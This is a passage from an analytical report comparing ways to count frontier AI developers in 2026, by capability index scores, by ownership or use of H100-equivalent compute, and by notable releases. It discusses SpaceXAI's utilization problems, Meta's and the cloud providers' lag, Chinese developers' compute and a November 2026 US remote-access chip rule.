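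| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5.4 | 5 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 6.1 | 5 |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6.3 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro, August version | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 10.5 | 9 |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling-Small | 150.2 | 12.3 | 11 |

The scores have two natural cutoffs. Anthropic and OpenAI are more than four points ahead of everyone else, and Meta is about three points ahead of the next developer below it. A limit of 8 points, or about seven months, therefore gives eight developers near the frontier. The order of the six below Anthropic and OpenAI means little, because they are within about two points of one another and each score has a 90% range four to five points wide.

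Five of the eight were already on the list of 12 developers above 10²⁵ FLOP, which omitted Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Seven of the 12 are no longer near the frontier or never were.

The count is much less stable when the cutoff is a fixed score than when it is a fixed distance from the leader. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a model above 155 on July 15, 2026, but all eight developers had one by August 13.

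The September data is somewhat dated. Globaia, which charts AI trends for the public, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 on the index in November. That is over 11 points more than Fable 5 scored in June, while the earlier trend would have added about six over the same period. Google, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI have also released newer models, so the gaps in the table may have changed.

#### Notable models in a year

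The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), gives the loosest of the three counts. It counts the 2025 models in Epoch AI's hand-picked dataset of notable models as of February 12, 2026. A model can qualify as notable by advancing the state of the art, being historically significant or attracting many citations.

The dataset had 95 such models for 2025, and 87 of them came from companies alone. The report's chart names 20 organizations. OpenAI leads with 19 models, followed by Google with 12, Alibaba with 11, Anthropic with seven and xAI with five. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are not on the chart.

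Stanford HAI warns that the dataset is not a census. It is also a poor guide to who is at the frontier, because frequent releases raise a developer's count. For the year, it lists four notable models from LG's research arm and three each from Meta and the University of Illinois.

| What the analyst counts | Cutoff | Organizations | Date of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers by training compute | 10²⁵ FLOP | 12 | Mid-2025 |
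| Developers by capability score | Within 8 points of the best | 8 | September 2026 |
| Organizations with notable models | At least one in 2025 | At least 20 | February 2026 |
| Users of computing capacity | 1 million H100e | 4 to 6 | Late 2026 |

The capability index is the best of the three to compare with a capacity-based count because it is the most recent, measures how good the models are, and does not depend on estimates of anyone's chips.

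### Where capacity and models disagree

Eleven organizations either own at least 1 million H100e or have a model within 8 points of the best. The first table sorts them by what they own.

| By owner | Model near the frontier | No model near the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 million H100e | Google, Meta, SpaceXAI | Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle |
| Less than 1 million H100e | Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Moonshot, OpenAI | None of the 11 |

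Sorting the organizations by capacity and by released models gives the same result for only three of the 11. The second table sorts all 11 by the capacity they can use for their own models.

| By user | Model near the frontier | No model near the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 million H100e | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | None known |
| Less than 1 million H100e | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, SpaceXAI | Oracle, probably Amazon and Microsoft |

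This time the count and the released models give different results for only four companies. The number would rise to six if Amazon and Microsoft each used more than 1 million H100e for their own models, which is possible.

Counting large users instead of large owners improves the count mostly by removing companies that have no model near the frontier. Three of the six large owners have no such model, whereas all four known large users have one. Counting users finds only slightly more of the eight developers with models near the frontier, four instead of three.

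The 8-point limit is a judgment call, but counting users works better with other limits too. The next table treats Amazon and Microsoft as below 1 million H100e.

| Limit for "near the frontier" | Developers within it | Off the diagonal by owner | Off the diagonal by user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 points (three months) | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 8 points (seven months) | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 14 points (one year) | 10 | 10 | 6 |

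Under the strictest limit, no organization counts as both a large owner and a leading developer. OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent almost all of their chips, have the two best models.

Several names in these tables could be in the wrong cell. SpaceXAI had more chips when it released Grok 4.6 in August than it has now. Colossus 2 held 1.1 million H100e at the time. Anthropic's original contract covered about a quarter of that, which left at most about 830,000 for SpaceXAI and Cursor. That is still below the cutoff, but close enough that if the estimate for the site is wrong, SpaceXAI could belong in the row above.

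All Chinese companies together owned 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or roughly 1 million H100e. It is therefore unlikely that any one of the three Chinese developers had that much, but this is an inference from a total that leaves out chips Chinese companies rent abroad.

Amazon and Microsoft may have better models than the index suggests. Their newest scored models date from December 2024, and Epoch AI scores only models with results on at least four benchmarks. A company that rarely publishes benchmark results can be missing from the index even if its models are good.

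### How much warning capacity gave

A capacity-based count would be most useful if it included a developer before its models reached the frontier. Whether it does so can be tested at the few sites where both the opening date and the first model trained there are known.

Colossus 1 is the clearest case. Elon Musk announced at the start of September 2024 that its first 100,000 chips were running, and xAI released Grok 3 about five and a half months later, in February 2025. It released its next model, Grok 4, in July.

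In December 2024, xAI's Grok-2 was 12 points behind OpenAI's o1 on the index, a gap of about ten months at the current rate of progress. When Grok 4 came out, it was within one point of the best model. An analyst who added xAI to the list when Colossus 1 opened would have done so about ten months before a count based on the top scores. An analyst who watched the construction could have added xAI up to four months earlier still.

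Colossus 2 has taken longer. Its first cluster was running by October 2025, and in May 2026 SpaceX said in a filing quoted by Willison that Grok 5 was "currently being trained" there. The leaderboard for Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a benchmark of tax work, includes a DeepSeek model labeled October 17, when the first cluster had been running for about a year, but its newest Grok model is still Grok 4.7.

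However, Grok 5 may not be the first model trained at Colossus 2. Musk said in May that SpaceXAI had already moved its training there, so Grok 4.5, released in July, could have been trained at the site. In that case the interval was about nine months.

| Site | Running by | First model | Released | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | September 2024 | Grok 3 | February 2025 | 5.5 months |
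| Goodyear, Arizona | May 2024 | Probably GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | At least 9 months |
| Colossus 2 | October 2025 | Possibly Grok 4.5, otherwise Grok 5 | July 2026, or not by mid-October 2026 | 9 months, or more than a year |
| New Carlisle | June 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The Goodyear date is when OpenAI probably began training GPT-4.5, so the site may have opened earlier. Anthropic released four Claude models in the six months after the first buildings opened at New Carlisle, and it is unclear which, if any, it trained there.

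In the three cases with an estimate, the chips were running about five months to a year before the model came out. That is useful warning, but three cases, two of them involving the same company, are too few to establish a typical interval.

Capacity can also give a warning far too early. Meta expected to have about 600,000 H100e by the end of 2024, more than OpenAI was using at the time, but its Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, was almost 12 points behind the best model. Meta didn't get within about six points until April 2026, with Muse Spark. A threshold of 1 million H100e would have given no warning for Moonshot or DeepSeek.

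### How counts of released models go wrong

A count of released models leaves out models that developers keep private. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reported in August that the leading labs had more capable models in reserve, including some they considered too sensitive to release.

The outside evaluator METR studied Anthropic's progress in the autumn of 2026, with access to scores for unreleased models. Globaia reports that METR estimated a faster pace than Anthropic had published, mainly because METR included newer unreleased models. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't use it to update a ranking.

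Models are also released some time after they are trained. OpenAI probably finished training GPT-4.5 in September 2024 and released it five months later. A released model may not keep its rank for long. GPT-4 had the best score for about a year, but Epoch AI finds that the next-longest lead, by o1, lasted a little over three months.

A model's standing can depend on the measure used. Axios reported that Grok 4.6 was about even with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. On Epoch AI's index, Grok 4.6 is five points, or about four months, behind GPT-5.6 Sol. User votes can give another order. According to Stanford HAI, xAI was second in March 2026 on the Arena leaderboard, where people compare models' answers, ahead of Google and OpenAI.

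Developers can also tune their models to the benchmarks. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If so, the real gap between open and closed models is wider than the four-month average Epoch AI measured in 2026.

Results on Surge AI's tax benchmark fit this concern. Kimi K3 is level with Google's best model on the September index, but it passed none of its attempts at the tax tasks, while Google's newer Gemini 4 Argon passed 3.2%. This is weak evidence, because Gemini 4 Argon came out later than Kimi K3 and the test is narrow and very strict. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed only 10.8% of its attempts.

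A good score doesn't show that a developer could have trained the model from scratch. Some developers start from another company's published model and train it further. Others use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Both methods cost far less than building a leading model from scratch.

Stable Beluga 2 is an early example. Stability AI built it in July 2023 by further training Meta's Llama 2-70B, which had come out two days earlier. It scores three points higher than Llama 2-70B on Epoch AI's index, so ranking organizations by score would put Stability AI ahead of Meta, even though Meta had done nearly all of the training. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP avoids this problem by not counting modified versions of a model separately.

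### How counts of capacity go wrong

Counts based on computing capacity have the opposite weakness, because they include chips that nobody is using to develop a leading model. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped American developers together used less than half of the world's operating AI computing power at the end of 2025. The rest probably went to smaller language model developers, to running open models, and to fields such as video, biology and robotics.

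Even at a company with a leading lab, many chips do other work. Google says about half of its computing power for machine learning goes to its cloud business. Some of that runs Gemini for business customers, and some runs other companies' software. At Meta, the systems that choose posts and advertisements are also large AI models, so running them looks the same as frontier research from outside the building.

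Counting users instead of owners removes the chips that owners rent to other companies, and estimates for each lab remove some of the remaining chips. Neither step measures whether a developer has the researchers, training data or methods to use its chips well, or whether it wants to build a frontier model.

Counting by computing capacity and counting by released models produce different errors, so each can help correct the other. If a company has a lot of capacity but its models stay far behind the frontier for a year, as Meta's did, an analyst has reason to rank it lower among the contenders. If a developer not known to have much capacity releases a model near the frontier, the analyst should check for rented chips, distillation and tuning to benchmarks before concluding that the compute threshold is too high.

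### Which count to use

The capability index is the best starting point for finding out who is at the frontier now. In the September data, it shows two leaders and six developers close behind. Because leads are short, the analyst should use scores from the past month or two where possible and compare at least two indexes. The analyst should also warn that the best unreleased models could change the order.

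Capacity is more useful for judging who could reach the frontier within a year or two. The count should start with users and then add companies that could take back or reassign enough chips in that time. This adds SpaceXAI, Microsoft and Amazon to the four large users, but not Oracle, which shows little sign of wanting to train a frontier model. Capacity alone would miss Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek, so the count should also include any developer already within a year of the best score, which adds Z.ai and Thinking Machines too.

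To identify who could keep others from training frontier AI, we need to count the owners of computing clusters. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceXAI each own enough chips to affect who can train, and they can decide whom to accept as a new customer. Their power over existing customers depends on how soon they can end the contracts. The list is less informative about China, where developers can use domestic suppliers that are much harder to count.

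## Why a very large cluster does not always produce a leading model

SpaceXAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave have all had more computing power than you would expect from their models, for different reasons. SpaceXAI and Meta have since closed most of the gap. In early June 2026, only Anthropic and OpenAI had models that scored above 50 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. By mid-July six labs did, including SpaceXAI and Meta, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). The question for those two is why they were behind for so long with so many chips. The other four still have no model known to be near the frontier.

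### SpaceXAI

In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Grok 4.6 at 61, just behind two Anthropic models at 62 and 63 and 23 points above Grok 4.3, the current version in June. Grok 4.7 followed on September 21. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that in SpaceX's own tests, Grok 4.7 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on legal and chip design tasks but was behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on chip design. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since, so SpaceXAI has probably slipped back a little.

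#### The 11% figure

In April 2026, an internal memo at xAI, now called SpaceXAI, put the company's use of its chips at 11%. Business Insider first reported the memo, and The Information explained that the figure is model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of peak speed that appears in the formula for training compute. xAI had about 500,000 Nvidia GPUs at the time. A researcher at a competitor told The Information that most of xAI's rivals struggle to exceed 40%, and called 11% "appallingly low".

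A chip can be busy all day at 11% MFU if it spends most of each second waiting for data from memory or from other chips, so the number is not the share of chips in use. Bloomberg's story in the Miami Herald treated the number as a sign that xAI had more computing power than it needed. But if all 500,000 chips were busy, xAI had none to spare, and its problem was inefficient training. If half were idle and the rest ran at 22%, the average would also be 11%, provided that the memo counted the idle chips. The published details don't show which was the case. Either way, a company that reached 40% MFU could have done the same work with about 137,500 chips.

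An 11% utilization rate would be ordinary if xAI spent those weeks mostly on reinforcement learning, where Denain and Wu put utilization at 5 to 20%. The numerical precision behind the 11% figure is also unknown, and 11% of a chip's 8-bit peak is 22% of its 16-bit peak. Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4 imply utilization of at least 29% a year earlier, though for a single training run and from uncertain estimates. The memo is therefore good evidence that xAI was getting much less from its chips than you would expect from their number, but weak evidence of the cause.

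#### What went wrong at Colossus 1

Colossus 1 had worked well enough for Grok 3 and Grok 4. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (September 2025) called the site the largest fully operational cluster that worked as a single unit, excluding Google's training across several data centers.

The reported trouble began when the company tried to train on a larger scale. Ludlow (2026), in *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It*, reports that SpaceX had planned to train its most advanced models on three campuses at once. People familiar with the matter told him about three problems:

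- Data took too long to travel between Colossus 1 and the two other sites, which are more than 10 miles away.
- The network equipment was aging.
- Colossus 1 had several generations of chips, while the other sites were built more uniformly around Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

Distance alone is unlikely to be the cause. A signal crosses 10 miles of optical fiber in about 0.08 milliseconds, so even a thousand exchanges in a row would add less than a tenth of a second to a training step. Google has trained leading models across several data centers since 2023. Old or low-bandwidth links are a better explanation, and SpaceX could pay to replace them.

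The mix of chips may have been harder to work around. Musk listed 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 GB200s at Colossus 1, according to IT之家's *马斯克秀SpaceXAI公司AI算力，目标6个月跻身行业领先* (2026). In a synchronized run, the faster GB200s have to wait for the H100s at every step. The investment bank Mirae Asset Securities, in an analysis cited by Tom's Hardware, attributes the mix to xAI's haste in installing whatever chips it could get.

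The next table gives a worst case, in which every chip gets an equal share of the work and the faster chips are held to the speed of an H100. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, and a Blackwell chip counts as 2.53 H100e.

| Chips in the run, April 2026 | Total computing power | Usable in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 alone (230,000 chips) | 276,000 H100e | 230,000 H100e |
| Colossus 2 alone (220,000 Blackwell chips) | 557,000 H100e | 557,000 H100e |
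| Both together | 833,000 H100e | 450,000 H100e |

Mixing faster and slower chips wastes at most a sixth of Colossus 1's computing power, far too little to explain 11% utilization. But a training run across both sites could have been slower than one on Colossus 2 alone. Developers can avoid some of this loss by giving slower chips less data in each step, which takes extra engineering.

In his May post, Musk explained the deal more simply, saying that SpaceXAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2. Fortune (2026) likewise described SpaceX as renting out unused capacity, whereas Constantin wrote that SpaceX had no surplus and rented out the site because it couldn't make the site work for Grok. These accounts can all be partly true. If the company could not link its old site to its new ones, it would have had good reason to train at the new ones, leaving the old site free to rent out.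 Ludlow's sources are anonymous and SpaceX did not respond to his request for comment, but Musk's post doesn't contradict them, since he didn't say why training moved.

#### How SpaceXAI caught up

SpaceXAI achieved Grok's 23-point gain without increasing the computing power it had for itself. In April it had about 833,000 H100e at the two Colossus sites. By August it had rented out all of Colossus 1 and part of the enlarged Colossus 2, which left it and Cursor with at most about 830,000. The chips it kept were newer, more uniform and all at one site, so it could probably use more of them in a single training run.

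Musk also brought in SpaceX staff to help oversee xAI and improve its use of chips. SpaceX agreed to buy the coding company Cursor for $60 billion, and SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5 alongside Cursor, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Deutscher reports that engineers started Grok 4.7 from a new base model and gave it harder reinforcement learning tasks, which it worked on for longer. These changes overlapped, so it is impossible to say how much each one contributed.

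In September, Musk attributed the remaining gap to SpaceXAI having worked on AI for only three years, compared with six to ten for Anthropic and OpenAI. He said it could take the lead in about six months, or around the end of March 2027, if its progress continued. He also planned to have 1.1 million GB300 chips at Colossus 2 by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's estimate for late November is equivalent to about 580,000 Blackwell chips, barely more than the 550,000 that Musk listed as running in September, so the expansion appears to be behind his schedule.

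### Meta and Google

Meta's Llama 4 is the clearest case of a company with a large fleet of chips releasing a disappointing model. At release, it was about ten months behind the best model, although Meta had expected to have about 600,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2024, when OpenAI was using an estimated 384,000.

One reason is that Meta needs many of its chips for the recommender systems that rank content and advertisements. Epoch AI describes these systems as very effective at keeping users engaged, and Meta credits AI for recent growth in its advertising business. Moving those chips to its AI lab would therefore put revenue at risk.

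But ranking can explain only a little of Llama 4's gap. If ranking used about half of Meta's AI computing power, as outside analysts estimated for mid-2025, Meta still had about 300,000 H100e for everything else, nearly four-fifths of what OpenAI had. A developer with that much capacity should have been able to trail by less than ten months.

After Llama 4, Zuckerberg acted as though the problem was the team. He reorganized Meta's AI work, invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead the effort. He offered top researchers very large pay packages and promised the new lab "industry-leading levels of compute". About ten months after the Scale AI deal of June 2025, Meta released Muse Spark, which was about six points behind the best model.

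Meta's newer models have stayed close to the leaders without catching them. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis scored Muse Spark 1.3 at 48 on a new, harder version of its index, behind Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which tied for the lead at 53. A Meta employee told Axios in August that the company still felt behind the frontier labs.

Meta's AI lab also got far more chips, so the better team may not have been enough by itself. Epoch AI's central estimate for the end of 2025 is almost 1 million H100e, more than three times the 300,000 suggested above for a year earlier. Meta also began renting capacity from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, so it can give the lab more computing power without taking chips from its advertising systems.

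Google has the world's largest computing fleet, but in September its best model was about five months behind the frontier. It has released several Gemini 4 models since. Axios reported an exodus of leading AI researchers from Google, including its chief scientist, and setbacks with its flagship Gemini model. A shortage of chips is an unlikely cause of the lag, because Google DeepMind's estimated capacity at the end of 2025 was similar to OpenAI's and larger than Anthropic's.

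### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft and Amazon owned the largest fleets after Google's at the end of 2025. Microsoft trains its own models under the name MAI, and Amazon does so under the name Nova. Neither company has a recent model near the top of the main indexes, although few of their models have enough published results to rank.

Microsoft had reason to hold back because its earlier agreement with OpenAI barred it from independently pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The two companies lifted that restriction in October 2025. The revised agreement still limited how much computing power Microsoft could use for AGI models built with OpenAI's technology, but the limit was well above the size of the leading systems of the time.

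Microsoft's own program was small when the restriction ended. In August 2025, the company introduced MAI-1-preview, trained on about 15,000 H100s. Those chips provided less than half a percent of the computing power Microsoft owned at the end of that year, and about a twentieth of what a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need. A program of this scale would take time to reach the frontier even with enough chips. The contract therefore explains Microsoft's late start better than it explains the company's position in late 2026, more than a year later.

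Amazon has no known restriction of this kind. But both companies have a commercial reason not to put their own models first, since each runs one of the world's three largest cloud businesses. They can earn money from leading models without training any, by renting chips to AI labs and selling customers access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Every chip they give to their own researchers is also one they can't rent out.

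That is an inference from their business, because neither company publishes how it divides its chips. Epoch AI describes three main uses at the hyperscalers (cloud customers, their own AI labs, and AI inside other products) and says it doesn't know which is largest. Epoch presumes that the labs at Google and Meta use much more computing power than those at Microsoft and Amazon. If Microsoft or Amazon were giving its lab a million H100e, the lab's weak results would need an explanation closer to the one for Meta's weak results in 2025.

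### Landlords and governments

Oracle and CoreWeave are simpler cases because their business is renting out chips. CoreWeave has 850 MW of active data center capacity, which would be about 690,000 H100e at Colossus 1's ratio of computing power to electricity. Epoch AI thinks CoreWeave probably owned more computing power than xAI at the end of 2025, though less than Oracle.

These companies are good at installing and running hardware. In May 2025, CoreWeave needed about three months to turn newly delivered equipment into capacity it could charge for, and by late 2025 it needed only weeks. That skill helps tenants train models, but designing a model takes researchers who choose the architecture, prepare the data, run the experiments and build the reinforcement learning tasks.

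To train a frontier model, a landlord would first need chips it had not promised to anyone. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days takes about 325,000 H100e, or three of the eight buildings at Abilene, and OpenAI has rented all eight. At $2 per H100-hour, the landlord would give up about $1.4 billion in rent for the final run. If final runs were about a tenth of its research computing, as at OpenAI in 2024, the whole program would cost about $14 billion in lost rent, before salaries and data. The landlord would also be competing with its own customers. By May 2026, GPU rental prices had risen about 30% since the start of the year, which made renting out chips even more attractive.

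Government supercomputers are too small and are also busy with other work. The US national laboratories use theirs for scientific simulations as well as AI. El Capitan, the largest known public machine in early 2025, was equivalent to roughly 44,000 H100s. If it did nothing else and ran as efficiently as xAI's chips, it would take almost eight months to repeat Grok 4's training run. Governments also support what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI" projects, which made up about 15% of its AI sales in 2025, but companies appear to own most of those chips.

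### Signs that a cluster is not producing a leading model

Several signs can alert an analyst before a count of released models does. Each also has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Example | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low utilization | xAI's 11% in April 2026 | Reinforcement learning uses chips less fully than pre-training |
| Capacity offered for rent | Colossus 1 in May 2026 | The owner has moved its training to a newer site |
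| Mixed hardware | Three generations of chips at Colossus 1 | The owner uses each type for separate jobs |
| Departing staff | All of xAI's founders except Musk | The company is hiring a new team |
| Missing releases | Grok 5 | The company has released other models first |

For xAI, most of these signs appeared within weeks of one another. Ross Nordeen, who had worked on computing power at xAI and was its last remaining founder besides Musk, left around April. He joined Anthropic's compute team in May, on the day Anthropic announced that it was renting Colossus 1. Grok 5 was already late by then. R&D World had reported rumors of a release in the first quarter of 2026, and there was still no sign of it in mid-October.

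An analyst who used these signs to forecast SpaceXAI's progress would have been wrong. Grok 4.5 came out two months after the Colossus 1 deal, and a month later Grok 4.6 was level with OpenAI's best public model. The signs accurately reflected xAI's position over the previous six months, when it was behind, but were little help in predicting the next six. Musk had also said in April that the company was training models with 6 trillion and 10 trillion parameters. This was evidence that it still meant to compete, and an analyst should have weighed it against the signs of trouble.

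Of these signs, rental contracts are the most useful, because large ones often appear in company filings and renting out chips directly reduces the number the owner can use. Outsiders could learn more about a lab's efficiency from its utilization, but they usually learn that figure only from leaks. A missing release is hard to interpret, although it is easy to see, because a company can rename a model, delay it or keep it private.

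### Whether a company can hire its way to the frontier

Some would argue that these cases matter little, because a company with idle chips can hire a team faster than a team can build a site. Meta released Muse Spark about ten months after the Scale AI deal. SpaceXAI and Cursor were already working together in May 2026 and released Grok 4.5 in July. Peers, in *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*, partly credits Cursor for SpaceX's progress. Colossus 2 took 21 months to go from cleared land to 1.25 GW, even though SpaceX builds unusually fast.

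Owning a large cluster is less of an advantage if a team can rent one. Anthropic began paying for Colossus 1 the month the companies announced the deal, while Meta's new team took far longer to produce a model. But renting requires an owner with a large site to spare, and rising rental prices suggest that few have one. If the shortage gets worse, owning the chips will become a bigger advantage.

Hiring has brought Meta and SpaceXAI close to the frontier, but so far neither is clearly in front, even with deals worth $14.3 billion and $60 billion. Both also had chips they could give to their new teams. Oracle could hire the same researchers, but its tenants already control most of its chips in practice.

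## Developers near the frontier with far less computing power

In September 2026, the Chinese developers Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek had models within about half a year of the best, although none of them is known to have the 1 million H100e that the higher bar requires. DeepSeek had already raised this problem with counting developers by capacity at the end of 2024, with a model it trained on about 2,000 chips.

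### What DeepSeek-V3 took to train

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and published unusually full figures on the model in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which match the H100's peak speed, for 2.788 million chip-hours. The training data contained 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token.

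Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use, a standard approximation, so pre-training took:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The usual formula, based on chips and time, provides a check on the published figures. Pre-training lasted 54 days, during which the cluster could have done 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP at its peak 16-bit speed. The implied utilization is 35%, which is plausible, so the figures are consistent.

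Frontier training runs at the time were much larger. GPT-4o took an estimated 3 to 15 times as much computation as V3, and GPT-4.5 took 36 to 170 times as much. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold for late 2026, would take 300 times as much as V3.

GPT-4o is the fairer comparison. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By then GPT-4o was seven months old, and OpenAI had released a stronger model, o1. DeepSeek had roughly matched a slightly older model with perhaps a tenth of the computation, which is impressive but far from a hundredfold reduction.

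#### What the $5.6 million covers

The widely quoted cost of V3, $5.576 million, is the number of chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It covers pre-training, post-training, and a stage that taught the model to handle longer texts. DeepSeek states that the figure excludes earlier research and test runs. It also excludes salaries and the cost of developing R1, the DeepSeek reasoning model whose outputs helped train V3.

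If final runs took the same share of research computing at DeepSeek as at OpenAI or Z.ai, DeepSeek's research computing would have cost about $45 to $58 million in total. Buying a cluster of 2,048 chips, instead of renting it for two months, would have cost about $70 million at the roughly $35,000 per chip that xAI's Colossus cost. These sums are small next to the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024, but they are about ten times the headline figure.

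### How many months the newest Chinese models trail

The newest Chinese models are larger. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, four times as many as V3. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), K3 beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI on a front-end coding test, while American policymakers were taking comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind.

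Broader tests show a larger gap. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, including two that developers could not have trained on. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model similar to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before GLM-5.2. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the analyst scaling01 (2026) measured Kimi K3's lag on two indexes and got very different results. The table compares these results with Epoch AI's index from September.

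| Model | Measured with | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's benchmarks, May | About 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, August version | Epoch AI's index, September | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's benchmarks, July | About 6 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max (Alibaba) | Epoch AI's index, September | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | Epoch AI's index, September | 4 |
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis' index, July | 1 to 2 |

The last row deserves the least weight. As scaling01 points out, agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of that index, and developers can train specifically for such tasks. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 scored below a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

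The best Chinese models of 2026 were probably four to eight months behind the best American models when they came out. The lag then grows until the developer's next release. American models reached Kimi K3's level in about March 2026, so a developer that has not improved on Kimi K3 is now about nine months behind.

All these figures measure how long ago the leaders were at the follower's current level. The follower may need longer than that to reach the leaders' current level. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, and in July scaling01 projected that Moonshot would match it around the end of December. That gap is almost nine months, compared with about five for Kimi K3 by the backward-looking measure.

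### China's share of the world's chips

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 1 million Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI finds that this share has fallen over time and is smaller than the share of any single top American hyperscaler. In 2025, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed, after tighter US rules interrupted Nvidia's official sales.

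China's 5% share leaves out smuggled chips. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, whom Epoch AI cites, estimate that smugglers brought more than 100,000 A100s and H100s into China in 2024, and the trade continued in 2025. But even an extra 200,000 H100 equivalents would raise that share only to about 6%.

Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba's data center in Zhangbei doubled its computing power to about 130,000 H100e in early January 2026, when Amazon's New Carlisle site had about 470,000. Colossus 2 now has 11 times as much as Zhangbei had then.

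Zhangbei is small for a frontier site, but it could still run a large training job. Grok 4 took an estimated 246 million H100-hours to train, which Zhangbei's 130,000 H100e could supply in 79 days. This calculation optimistically assumes that Alibaba's chips train as efficiently as xAI's did and are used for nothing else. Even so, a Chinese developer with one such site might repeat the largest known training run of 2025 about a year later.

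### Chips rented abroad

The 5% also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, and nobody has a good estimate of how many there are. A count of owners has the same problem with OpenAI and Anthropic, which own few of the chips they use, but those two companies disclose many of their contracts.

Outsiders may not be able to tell who owns or uses a large data center. Epoch AI estimates that DayOne Nusajaya, in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, had 280,000 H100e in January 2026, more than twice as much as Zhangbei. Epoch's dataset names neither an owner nor a user for the chips. Nothing in the data shows that the tenants are Chinese, but if they were, the site would add more than a quarter to China's total.

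Some users become known through news reports. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) links to coverage of a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a YTL data center in Johor. Alibaba would not appear in a list of the site's owners or operators.

Moonshot also appears to have used more advanced chips than its location in China would suggest. Ferreira (2026) reports in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* that, according to the US government, the company bought Nvidia Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds to help train its models. No chip count has been published, so Kimi K3 is weak evidence of how little computing power a developer needs.

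#### The US license rule of November 2026

A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions on American technology, according to the Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS, 2026).

The rule applies to the chips, not directly to the rental contract. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a license if they know the chips will go to a data center providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or with a parent company there. The requirement also applies if an operator imports chips for one customer and later wants to rent them to a Chinese one.

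"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. An H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or about 15,800 TPP, which gives a threshold of:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100e

The threshold is equivalent to about four racks of Nvidia's GB200s, or little more than a third of the cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3. Operators can't avoid it by dividing the work among networked data centers, because the rule applies to the combined total for linked sites. The rule therefore covers any cluster large enough to matter for frontier training.

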